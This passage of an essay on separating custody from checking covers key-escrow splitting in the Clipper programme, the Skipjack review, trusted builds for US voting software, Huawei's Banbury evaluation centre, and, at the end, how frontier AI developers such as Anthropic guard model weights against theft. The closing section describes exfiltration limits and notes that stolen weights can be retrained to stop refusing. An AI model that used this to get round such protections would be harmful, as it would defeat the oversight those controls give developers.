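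More checkers of the same kind would probably have helped little. A second accountant from Simon's contractor could have watched for theft, but could also have stolen the pieces. McDonald's could instead have hired its own accountant, changed the person regularly, and had different people carry the pieces and run security. In the lottery, someone other than Tipton could have installed the approved copy and kept him from changing it alone. These changes would not have required anyone else to learn the secret.

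There were practical reasons for giving both jobs to one man. Tipton understood the generators, and Wisconsin's lottery relied on him for updates and technical purchases. A separate installer would have needed some of the same skill, and small state lotteries had formed the association partly to share such work. But installing an approved program takes much less expertise than writing one, so installation was probably the easiest part of the job to separate.

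A stolen prize is also easier to trace than a stolen key. The Soviets could read the Navy's messages without telling anyone, whereas Jacobson and Tipton needed someone to come forward and claim the money. Even so, Jacobson's fraud lasted about twelve years and Tipton's at least six. A custodian who stole a secret that could be used without a public claim could well go undetected for longer.

These cases do not show how often heads of security steal. One came to light because an informer talked and the other because Tipton bought a ticket on camera. A more careful thief might never have appeared in a court record, and neither would an honest person who held the same two jobs. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of organisations that combined the duties, including those with no known theft, and a way to find unnoticed thefts. To measure how much separation helps, the researcher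 would also need the same information about organisations that separated the duties.

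## Outside reviewers and split keys in the Clipper chip programme

In 1993 five outsiders accepted the US government's invitation to examine a secret cipher called Skipjack. They saw the whole design, whereas the outside firm that examined the lottery association's software saw only the code that the association gave it. NSA, which also produced the Navy's keys, had designed Skipjack for the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into telephones to encrypt calls. The government planned to keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could still listen to calls.

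The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the plan on 16 April as a voluntary programme. According to USACM (1994), the US policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, the Justice Department had worried about telephones it could not tap. In 1992 AT&T had announced a mass-market telephone that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had published. After officials approached the company, it withdrew that version and produced one with the Clipper chip.

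### How police could recover a key

Escrow means leaving a secret, or part of one, with a third party who releases it only on stated conditions. For Clipper, the condition was legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order.

At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key to encrypt that conversation. Each chip also had a permanent "unique key". The chip encrypted the session key with its unique key and added its identification number. It then encrypted the result with a "family key" that all the chips shared, and sent it to the other telephone.

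Police tapping the line could put this data through a computer called a decrypt processor, which used the family key to read the chip's number. The police then sent the number to the two escrow agents, with proof that they were authorised to tap the line. Each agent supplied its part of the chip's unique key. With both parts, the processor could recover the session key and use it to decrypt the conversation.

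A unique key was far more valuable than a session key because it worked for every call the chip had encrypted or would encrypt. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that adopted the system for government use, conceded that the first chip had no technical control to prevent this. The agents therefore had to guard the key parts for as long as the calls remained sensitive.

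### Splitting a key so that half is useless

Splitting a key by simply cutting it in two gives each holder a large advantage. Skipjack's keys had 80 binary digits, so someone who knew 40 of them would have only about a trillion possibilities to try for the rest. A machine making ten billion attempts a second would finish in under two minutes, compared with about four million years for the whole key.

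The Clipper system used a better method, based on an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. To split the key K = 1011, for example, a computer picks a random number A and calculates B as the exclusive-or of K and A.

| Number | Value | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| K, the key | 1011 | The chip |
| A, the random number | 0110 | One escrow agent |
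| B, the exclusive-or of K and A | 1101 | The other escrow agent |

Combining A and B in the same way gives 1011 again, so the two agents together can recover the key. Neither agent alone can learn anything about K. The agent with A has a random number that does not depend on K. The agent with B can't rule out any key either, because for each of the sixteen possible values of K, exactly one A would have produced 1101, and every A was equally likely.

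This argument requires A to be unpredictable. In June 1994 Dorothy Denning, one of the five reviewers, answered questions about the system from outside cryptographers, and Bellovin (1994) circulated her answers in *a bit more information on key escrow*. She explained that the keys came from random values that each escrow agent supplied, together with whatever its officers typed at the keyboard. But the government had classified the exact function that turned these into keys, so outsiders could check the arithmetic of the split but had to trust the source of the numbers.

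### Who could do what

*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest account of the roles. Both were closely involved with the system, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

| Party | Job | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Designed Skipjack and developed the escrow system | Held no escrowed key parts |
| Mykotronx, a company in California | Programmed the chips | Its programmers could not act as escrow agents or police |
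| NIST and a division of the Treasury | Each held one part of every unique key | Could not program chips or decrypt calls |
| Two family key agents | Each held part of the family key | Never held parts of unique keys |
| The FBI, as the first police user | Requested keys and ran the decrypt processor | Needed a government lawyer to confirm the wiretap |
| Department of Justice | Set the rules for releasing keys and audited releases | Had no part in storing the keys |

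The split protected a key only while its parts were separate. A workstation at the programming site generated each unique key whole before splitting it, so an officer from each escrow agent had to be in the room. If one stepped out, everyone had to leave, and the officers double-locked the door. One member of the public complained that the chip did not enforce control by two parties. NIST agreed and said administrative rules would enforce it.

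The escrow officers carried their parts away on floppy disks in numbered packages that would show tampering, and stored the disks in safes with two combinations. They also encrypted each part with a key that required numbers from both agencies. An officer who copied his own agency's disks would therefore have had only an encrypted half of each key, whereas John Walker had profited from copying Navy key cards that nobody else was watching.

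The decrypt processor recombined the parts of the key. In the first version, a police officer had to order the processor to delete the key by the end of the authorised wiretap. If the escrow agents received no confirmation of the deletion, they were to tell the Justice Department. This is a useful check on a recipient who keeps a secret too long, although a confirmation does not prove that nobody copied the key first.

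These precautions were expensive. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The precautions had also barely been tested by mid-1994, as the agents had not yet released a key for a real wiretap.

The parties were also less independent than the table suggests. Both escrow agents were in the federal executive branch. According to a government statement that Godwin (1994) circulated, the government chose them because they could safeguard sensitive information and respond quickly to wiretaps. In 1993, before the government named the agents, some commenters on the proposed standard had objected that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. The Justice Department would audit the release of keys to the FBI, which was part of the department. NIST held key parts, employed the programme's manager, issued the standard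 and chose the outside reviewers. Splitting the key would stop one dishonest officer, but it offered much less protection against senior officials who wanted to misuse the whole system.

### Five reviewers and five weeks

The White House had promised in April that respected outside experts could study the cipher and publish their findings. NIST invited eleven people, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly without revealing how the cipher worked, and six declined.

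The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They were well qualified, but some had ties to the programme or to NSA's work. Maher was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the time, and Kent already knew some of the ciphers that NSA used for classified data.

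*SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the interim report, describes the generous access the reviewers were given. They first met from 21 to 23 June at a research centre in Maryland, where Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the reason for it. The head of NSA's evaluation team described his team's attempts to break Skipjack. The reviewers then worked separately for about four weeks, met again from 19 to 21 July and issued the report on 28 July.

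The reviewers did most of their own testing at NSA, on NSA's computer, and NSA staff helped to program and run it. Denning used tests that Brickell had specified and added suggestions from Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University. This kept the secret in one place, but it also meant that the reviewers relied on the cipher's maker for equipment and help, although they chose the tests.

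### What they tested

The reviewers began with exhaustive search, in which an attacker tries every key. A single processor of a Cray supercomputer would have needed more than 400 billion years. They also imagined a machine with 1.2 billion one-dollar chips that could finish in a year.

The panel then compared Skipjack with DES, whose keys were 24 bits shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the price of computing halved every eighteen months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much after 36 years (24 × 1.5) as breaking DES cost in 1993. The panel concluded that exhaustive search would pose no significant risk for 30 to 40 years. That conclusion also depends on DES being hard to break in 1993, and the panel's evidence for this was that nobody had demonstrated a way to do it.

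A shortcut attack uses some flaw in the cipher to find the key faster, and is much harder to rule out. The panel ran several tests for such flaws:

- Statistical tests looked for any pattern linking the encrypted text to the key or the original message. One set, which the *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993) describes, examined the cycles that a cipher produces when its outputs become new inputs.
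- Denning studied differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with known differences and looks for regularities in the results. She and her colleagues concluded that it would take at least as long as trying every key.
- The panel looked for weak keys, which make a cipher easier to solve. It saw no symmetry in the design that would create them, and tried two likely examples, the keys made up entirely of zeros and entirely of ones.
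- It checked for a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key, and found that Skipjack did not have it.

None of these tests found a problem, but they could not rule out a shortcut. Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on NSA's own design and evaluation process. NSA told them that dozens of its people had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year, and that the designers had changed the cipher in response.

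The panel was thus partly reviewing NSA's own check of Skipjack. NSA had assigned a separate team to attack the algorithm, which is better than leaving that job to the designer, and the panel could question the team's leader. But five people could not repeat the team's work in five weeks, so the panel relied heavily on what NSA had told it when it concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack.

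### Why the panel accepted secrecy

The panel also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. It had assumed throughout that an attacker knew the algorithm. The same assumption made J. Rives Childs's 1918 test of the Trench Code, in which he had the American code book, so demanding.

Even so, Brickell and colleagues thought the government had to keep the design classified. Anyone who knew it could build a telephone that worked with Clipper telephones but gave the police no usable key. Publication would also reveal techniques that NSA used in ciphers for classified information. Neither reason concerned the security of ordinary users' calls, and the secrecy denied those users the benefit of wider testing.

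Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, argued before a Senate subcommittee in May 1994 that a classified cipher would leave users with only the government's endorsement to rely on (Diffie, 1994, *Key Escrow*). He accepted that few users could judge a cipher themselves, but said they came to trust one through standards bodies, corporate security officers and professional societies. He also doubted that the design would stay secret, because somebody would eventually take a chip apart. NIST had estimated that the chip could resist a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million for one to four years.

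Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret algorithm when NIST asked for comments on the standard. Many of these people probably repeated a shared text, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals. The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the objection was right, but Diffie's argument does not depend on that number.

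NIST's description of the panel's purpose strengthened the critics' case. In a letter to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, NIST said that it had not set up the panel to advise the government. According to *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993), the letter said that the experts were there to satisfy themselves about the cipher "in order to encourage widespread acceptance of it in the marketplace". NIST therefore argued that the law opening advisory panels to public scrutiny did not apply, and added that NSA would hold any records prepared for the reviewers. An honest panel could still work under these conditions, but outsiders had little way to check how it reached its conclusions.

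### What cryptographers found in 1998

On 23 June 1998, after the Clipper programme had failed, the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) announced that NSA would release the Skipjack encryption algorithm, the first such algorithm it had declassified. Schneier's *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) explained that NSA wanted a software version of Fortezza, a security card for personal computers that used the same cipher. Software is much easier to take apart than a protected chip, so NSA could not use it and keep the algorithm secret.

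On 2 July, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) published the results of their first week of work on Skipjack in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. They studied a version of the cipher without three of the 320 exclusive-or operations that Skipjack performs on each block of text. An attacker who could get 512 chosen blocks encrypted could find this version's key in about a million steps, whereas trying every key would take about a million billion billion.

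The attack did not work on Skipjack itself, so the panel's conclusion stood. But it showed that a small change to the design would have badly weakened the cipher, which nobody could have learned from the panel's report. This can be read as a credit to NSA's designers, who had put those three operations in the right places, or as a sign that the cipher had less margin for error than they would have liked. Public analysts could debate the point and try to extend the attack because they all had access to the design and were not working to a deadline.

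The result also shows that open scrutiny can come late. Manufacturers had been putting the chip in telephones since 1993 or 1994. If the real cipher had lacked the three operations and NSA's evaluators had missed the problem, the chip's users would have been exposed for several years before anyone outside could warn them.

### What the panel was not asked to settle

The privacy of calls on a Clipper telephone depended on the strength of Skipjack, how the government generated keys, how the escrow agents stored them, what the chip actually contained and when officials could demand a key. Brickell and colleagues said that security depended on the whole system. They had begun to look at parts other than Skipjack, and Tuchman had studied how well the chips resisted being taken apart. The escrow system was still being designed, and the reviewers left the rest of their evaluation to a final report.

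Diffie gave an example of what a study of the cipher alone could miss. The keys that protected the escrow data were the same length as the session keys. An attacker able to search for one session key could, with a little more than twice the work, also find the chip's unique key and read every call that chip had ever encrypted. The attacker would first need to know the classified design and find the family key, but only once for all chips. The panel's figures show that such an attack was well beyond the computers of 1993. But they measured the work of finding one key, and the escrow system made a chip's unique key much more valuable to an attacker than a session key.

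USACM noted in June 1994 that a researcher had found a flaw in the surrounding escrow protocol, which was outside the question the panel had answered.

Officials nevertheless used the panel's finding to answer wider complaints. Many people had told NIST that they could not judge the standard without knowing who would hold the keys or how. NIST replied, among other things, that independent experts had examined the algorithm. This was true, but the experts had not yet reported on key custody. The government approved the standard in February 1994 without waiting for the final report, and in September Denning and Smid still cited only the interim one.

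The review showed that outsiders can test a secret design thoroughly enough to be useful without holding any live keys, much as outside evaluators now test AI models without holding their weights. Five more people learned how Skipjack worked, but none of them could decrypt a call. A wider review would not have needed the keys either, because an auditor could have watched a programming session, inspected the safes and compared the release records with the court orders. The main obstacle to a wider review in July 1993 was that much of the escrow system did not exist yet, but the government could have delayed approval until the system was finished and could be inspected.

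## Checking software and delivering it in US elections and British telecoms

The Clipper panel studied a cipher's design, and people who bought the telephones had to trust that the chips inside followed it. The same problem arises whenever an expert inspects software for a customer, because the program the customer installs may not be the one the expert inspected. A supplier can swap the program deliberately, as Eddie Tipton did with the lottery generators, or ship the wrong version by mistake.

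In the United States, the laboratory that checks a voting system also makes the approved copy of its software. In Britain, a specialist centre examined the source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, but Huawei still built the software and supplied it to the telephone companies.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler converts it into executable code, the instructions that a machine runs. This conversion is the main part of a "build". Inspectors prefer source code because executable code is very hard to follow, but a voting machine normally contains only executable code. An inspector therefore has to show that the approved source code produced a particular executable file, and that the machines in use contain that file.

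The second task is easier, thanks to the cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum much harder to forge than the one Tipton reportedly matched. A common method called SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes are almost certainly identical.

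An official can calculate the hash of the software on a machine and compare it with the approved hash. The official needs a trustworthy source for the approved hash, because someone who can change both the software and the list of approved hashes can make them match. A match also doesn't show that the software is well written, because any program has a hash.

The first task is much easier if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible, for example because the compiler writes the time into the file. Two builds of the same code then have different hashes, and an inspector can't tell from the hashes whether the supplier changed the code or only compiled it at a different time. With a reproducible build, the inspector can compile the approved source code and compare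 the result with the installed file, without having to trust the person who built it.

### How an American laboratory makes a trusted build

The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that Congress created in 2002, sets voluntary standards for voting systems and accredits private laboratories to test them. A laboratory makes a "trusted build" by compiling the software itself under controlled conditions and recording every step. The build does not have to be reproducible, but everyone else has to trust the laboratory to be careful and honest.

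The procedure is in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*. A Commission notice listed beside items from January 2026 still cited that version, but the Commission has drafted a replacement and may have adopted it since.

| Stage | What happens | Who holds the result |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | The laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code and records a hash of each part | Manufacturer and laboratory |
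| Preparing the computer | The laboratory erases a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, and records a hash | Laboratory |
| Compiling | The laboratory checks that the earlier hashes still match, compiles the code and makes installation disks | Laboratory |
| Testing | The laboratory installs that copy on the voting system under test and hashes every voting system file | Laboratory |
| Deposit | The laboratory delivers the source code, executable code, disks and build instructions | The Commission's repository |
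| Checking in the field | The manufacturer supplies tools for comparing a machine with the certified version | Election officials |

The laboratory erases the computer first because a program left on it could alter the build. The compiler and other tools could do the same, even if the source code of the voting software contained nothing malicious. *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies*, from the voting machine maker VotingWorks, describes one precaution. The company's build system checks every outside tool against a known hash, checksum or digital signature. This detects a tool that someone has changed since VotingWorks recorded the value, but not one that was already harmful.

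The laboratory has to install the trusted build on the test system before testing ends. If it tested one copy and compiled another for release, the released software could differ from the software it had tested. The contents list of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Modification Test Plan v4.0* (2026) puts the trusted build before formal testing, with no other "final" build afterwards.

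The manufacturer may watch the build but does not control the computer. This was less clear in 2008, when a U.S. Election Assistance Commission notice about its laboratory rules allowed work at a manufacturer's premises for a "witness or trusted build". That wording suggests that some laboratories watched the manufacturer do the work. The Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), in force since 9 March 2026, bars testing at premises that a manufacturer owns or controls, unless the Commission grants a waiver in exceptional circumstances.

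The laboratory deposits the build computer's storage drive, or a virtual copy of the whole machine, in a kind of escrow so that someone can reconstruct the build environment later. Voting systems often stay in use for well over a decade, by which time the original compiler may be hard to find. If the manufacturer later changes the software, the laboratory can take the old build environment out of storage, confirm its hash and compile only the changed files instead of starting again.

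Before the Commission grants a certificate, the manufacturer must send a letter confirming the build, the deposit and the checking tools. The manufacturer and a laboratory official both sign it under penalty of law.

### How the software reaches the polling station

The manual's build and deposit rules cover the approved copy as far as the repository, but not its route from there to a county's machines. The manufacturer can still make the final delivery. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's draft *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024) includes the "loading of programs for customer delivery" in its definition of a manufacturing facility. Some states instead have officials obtain the build from the laboratory, sometimes through a state office. States can add such rules because the federal programme is voluntary, and some have detailed standards of their own, such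 as the Virginia Department of Elections' *Voting System Certification Standard* (2026).

The manufacturer may also do technical work after the laboratory has finished. VotingWorks' *Secure Boot Signing* describes how the company works with SLI, a test laboratory. SLI makes the trusted build and uploads it to online storage that only SLI and VotingWorks can access. VotingWorks downloads it and checks the hashes while SLI observes, and then adds a digital signature. With secure boot, a machine refuses to start software that lacks a valid signature.

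This divides the work quite well, because the laboratory needs the manufacturer's signing key to produce software that the machines will accept. But the manufacturer could sign a different program when nobody from the laboratory is present. The machines would start it, and only a comparison with the approved hash would reveal the change. Signing normally alters a file, so somebody has to record the hash of the signed version that officials will install.

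### The case for letting the laboratory deliver

If officials always compared the hashes properly, the delivery route would hardly matter, because they would catch a changed file no matter who sent it. But altered software could report the hash of the genuine version, so a machine should not be used to check itself. Version 3.0 of the manual suggests tools that start the computer from a separate disk. The 2024 draft would require tools that obtain the hashes without using any software installed on the voting system. It also tells manufacturers to assume that officials have only a limited working knowledge of computers.

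A small county may therefore skip the check or do it badly. This is less dangerous if the laboratory delivers the build directly to the county, because the build then changes hands only once after approval. If the laboratory instead returns it to the manufacturer to pass on, the build changes hands twice and goes through a company that knows exactly how to change the software. Officials should still compare the hashes when delivery is direct.

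Direct delivery also doesn't give the secret to anyone new. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission lists voting system source code among the things that may be trade secrets, and the laboratory needs the code for its review whether or not it delivers anything. In the code-book cases, giving a checker a copy increased the risk of a leak, but here testing already creates that risk. The greater danger is that someone changes the software, which may not require a leak.

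### The laboratory as a target

The main objection is that the laboratory no longer just checks the software. It also builds the executable code, records the hashes and confirms that the two match. Under the 2024 draft, it would also produce the list of trusted hashes that officials use. If an intruder altered the compiler on the laboratory's build computer so that it added hidden instructions to the voting software, the laboratory would record the hash of the altered program, and every county's comparison would show a match.

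An attacker who broke into the laboratory could affect every place that used the build, whereas breaking into one county's office could affect that county's machines. Breaking into the laboratory would gain the attacker even more if it tested several manufacturers' systems.

A second party could reduce this risk by repeating the build and comparing the hashes. The Commission's repository should contain everything needed for this, and the manufacturer already has the source code. But the build would have to be reproducible, and the manual's procedure does not require anyone to repeat the build. The manufacturer has some reason to watch the laboratory closely, since a scandal over altered software would probably ruin the company. Its right to observe the build is therefore a useful check on the laboratory, although an observer would be unlikely to notice if someone had altered the compiler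 earlier.

Laboratory builds can also slow urgent repairs. An unauthorised change voids a system's certification, so a manufacturer that finds a serious fault in October can't send counties a corrected version without approval. The Commission has a separate procedure for provisional emergency changes before an election.

### The manufacturer pays the laboratory

The manufacturer also chooses the laboratory and pays its fees. A laboratory known for failing systems may lose customers, which gives it a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers it a bribe.

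The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has tried to limit this pressure. A laboratory must refuse any payment that depends on the result. A manufacturer can't change laboratories during testing, and if it withdraws a system and resubmits it, the original laboratory must do the testing. This stops a manufacturer from taking a failing system to a more lenient laboratory, though it can choose a different one for its next product.

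The laboratory may not test a system that it helped to develop. Any testing it did for the manufacturer outside a state or federal certification programme counts as development. The ban ends only when at least three years have passed, the manufacturer has changed both the hardware and software, and another laboratory has tested the system for certification. Employees who do the testing disclose their assets, debts and outside work every year, and the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children.

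In March 2026 the Commission also abolished waivers for conflicts of interest. It changed the definition of a conflict at the same time, because the old wording could have covered a laboratory's ordinary fees. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) explains that laboratories obviously have a financial interest in their own work and that this "does not create a conflict". That is reasonable for a single fee, which the laboratory earns whatever it finds, but less convincing for the next contract, which may depend on the findings. The Commission could weaken this incentive by collecting the fees and assigning the laboratories itself, although it would have to run a larger programme.

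NIST's accreditation programme reviews each laboratory a year after its first accreditation and every two years after that. The Commission also reviews each laboratory every two years, reading its policies and watching tests in progress. It can suspend a laboratory that does not correct a fault, and the commissioners can vote to withdraw its accreditation. These reviews can show whether a laboratory follows good procedures, but they might not find a build that someone altered on one particular day.

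### The Huawei centre in Banbury

British telephone companies bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, and the government worried that the Chinese state might use it to spy or to disrupt the network. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened what became the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, where staff examined the company's products and their source code. The centre was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the summary of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.

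The people checking Huawei's products were therefore Huawei employees. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this and wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to take over the staffing. A government review later that year kept the staff inside the company, partly because this gave them easier access to its code and engineers. It also recommended creating an oversight board and giving GCHQ a larger role in appointing senior staff.

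The board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, later chaired it, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* dates the evaluation centre itself to 2014 and states that the NCSC absorbed it in 2016. Both claims seem to come from confusing the centre with the bodies that supervised it, since Huawei still owned the centre in 2019.

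The government required the staff to hold Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. New recruits worked under escort until it came through, which could take about six months. This protected against an employee with divided loyalties, but it made recruitment, already difficult, harder. The board called the centre's researchers world-class. *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on the blog Shape of Code, was sceptical. It repeated hearsay that the centre had good mathematicians but struggled to attract good software engineers, who could earn more elsewhere. The difference in pay is at least plausible.

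The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and reported no major concerns. Such an audit can show whether headquarters interferes with budgets, appointments or reports, but not whether Huawei has given the centre the same source code it uses for its customers' equipment.

The board's reports suggest that the centre was not protecting its employer. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it found no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The NCSC attributed the faults to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted them.

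Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation* describes the board's sixth annual report, from 2020, which disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board still had no confidence that Huawei could complete its programme of improvements. The Total Telecom article, which seems to cover the 2021 report, mentions "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software engineering and security quality over three years.

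A company's own employees had told its most important British critics, year after year, that its products were badly made. Their clearance and the government-led board probably made this easier. This is a good result for checkers paid by the manufacturer, although nobody outside can know what they would have found if they had worked for someone else.

### Matching the inspected code to the network

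The centre had much more trouble proving that it was inspecting the right code. Huawei compiled its software and supplied it directly to the telephone companies. To show that an inspection applied to the software in a working network, the centre needed to compile the source code it held and get the same executable file that a telephone company had installed. The board called this binary equivalence.

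According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, which appears to describe the 2018 report, the NCSC wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in Britain so that the centre could make this comparison routinely. Huawei's build process was not ready for this because some of its tools gave different results from the same source code, and the company did not properly control the versions and settings it used. In 2019 the board still could not be confident that British networks were running exactly the code the centre had examined.

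Components from other companies also made Huawei's software harder to check. According to Capacity Media, the NCSC found that Huawei did not sufficiently control security-critical outside software used in a variety of products. Some of this software was due to lose long-term support in 2020. If a product contains several copies of the same component, an inspector may approve one while an older, weaker copy remains elsewhere.

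The missing link made the centre's access more useful for finding faults than for giving the government the assurance it wanted. If the centre found a careless mistake in the source code, the installed version very probably contained it too, and the telephone companies could act on the warning. If it found nothing wrong, they learned much less, because the installed program might have come from different code.

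A separate audit in April 2021 was more favourable. In *NESAS Audit Report*, Araby, Paramatmuni and Jiang (2021) assessed Huawei's development of 4G and 5G base stations under a security scheme run by the GSM Association, the mobile industry's trade body. After a four-day audit, they rated its automated builds, control of the build environment and protection of software integrity as compliant. This may reflect real improvement, but the auditors were judging only whether Huawei's development process met the scheme's requirements. Huawei's customers could still have been running software built under an older process, and such an audit does not match any particular file in a British network to its source code.

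### The centre after 2021

In July 2020 the government banned British telephone companies from buying new Huawei equipment for their 5G networks after the end of that year, and told them to remove the Huawei equipment already in those networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American restrictions on the chips Huawei could use. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around other chips, which would make their security much harder to judge. The centre's reports had damaged confidence in Huawei but did not directly cause the ban.

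The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) was the seventh in the series, covering 2020 to 2021, and no eighth seems to have appeared. The centre still had work to do after that, because the companies had several years to remove the 5G equipment and Huawei products remained in other parts of the network. It is unclear whether the centre was still operating in October 2026. The government has published no obvious replacement for the annual reports, so outsiders can no longer follow any progress on binary equivalence.

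### Control over delivery

Both groups of checkers could read the source code, but the American laboratory also compiles the software itself, so it knows that the approved copy came from that code. The British centre had to reconstruct the link between code and software afterwards, using tools and records that Huawei had not designed for the purpose. It could study the code for years without knowing exactly what a telephone company had installed.

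The laboratory can also withhold the test report that a manufacturer needs for federal certification. The Huawei centre could report a fault to the telephone companies and the government, but it could not stop a delivery. Even a serious finding led only to a request that Huawei improve its engineering, and by 2020 the board had been waiting two years for convincing evidence of improvement.

The British government could have asked the centre to compile and distribute the software, as American laboratories do. This would probably have been much harder than it is for voting machines. A certified voting system changes rarely, and election officials can plan around a long approval. Telephone companies run many different products and need frequent updates, some of them to close security holes that criminals are already using. A few dozen people in Banbury could not have built every version quickly.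 Distributing the software would also have given foreign intelligence services a strong reason to attack the centre. And because the centre was part of Huawei, the change would have done little to reassure anyone who distrusted the company.

It might have been better to let Huawei keep delivering updates and have the centre decide which ones telephone companies could install. The companies would have installed an update only if its hash matched that of the program the centre had built from the source code. Huawei could not then have substituted a different program, and the centre would not have had to run a distribution service. But if the government had introduced this rule in 2019, it would have stopped most updates, because Huawei's builds were not yet reproducible enough for the hashes to match.

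## Who holds AI model weights and who checks that they are secure

In the voting-machine and Huawei cases, inspectors worried that someone would install a different program from the one they had read. AI developers share that worry, but theft of the model weights is probably the greater danger. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

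The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, usually hold and distribute their own weights, and they also do most of the security checking. Governments have begun to write rules about protecting weights, but few of these rules require an outsider to check the protection.

### Weights compared with a code book

As with the Navy's key cards, a thief can copy weights without taking the original, so counting the files would not reveal the theft.

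Weights are much bigger than a code book. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 Risk Report. A developer can make a file that size slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. A two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes to copy out at one gigabyte a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security staff time to notice. Such a limit can be practical because a model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little space. A thief could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Cutting it to a quarter of its size would reduce the 23 days to about six, but would probably make the model somewhat worse. A network limit also would not stop someone from copying the file to a drive and walking out with it.

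The weights of a commercial model are in use day and night on many machines, some of which belong to other companies, so they can't be locked away between uses as a ship's custodian can lock a code book in a safe between messages. Anthropic, for example, offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A developer can encrypt the stored weights, but the chips normally need them decrypted to run the model. The developer's security therefore depends partly on its cloud suppliers, much as the Navy's depended on the custodian of every ship.

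Weights are also much harder to replace than a daily key. Training a new model is very expensive, and a stolen copy loses value only gradually, as better models become widely available.

The custodian of model weights has one advantage over the Navy, which is that a computer can log every time a program reads a file. Photographing a card leaves no record on the card. The log can reveal copying if it is complete, the thief cannot edit it and somebody checks it.

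### How Anthropic guards its weights

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company uses it for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its security measures are meant to prevent theft of the weights by anyone not working for a government. The February 2026 report lists ten main controls, which the table puts into four groups.

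| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Keeping unauthorised people away from the weights | A second employee approves requests for access; only approved company devices can log in; staff use hardware security keys; privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour; systems reject requests from unapproved network locations |
| Keeping hostile software out | Employees' devices run only pre-approved software; the company separates sensitive networks from others |
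| Keeping copies in | Limits on the rate of outgoing data; a block on storing weights outside the company's security perimeter |
| Noticing an attack | Central logs, with software that looks for unusual patterns |

The list had not changed by August, judging by *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the next report. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it removed them from the public version without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell which controls are limited or how seriously.

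Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve a request seems weaker than the Navy's two-person integrity, which required two people to be present whenever a key was out of its safe. The published description does not mention anyone watching what the first employee does after approval, so Anthropic has to rely on logs and limits on outgoing data for that oversight.

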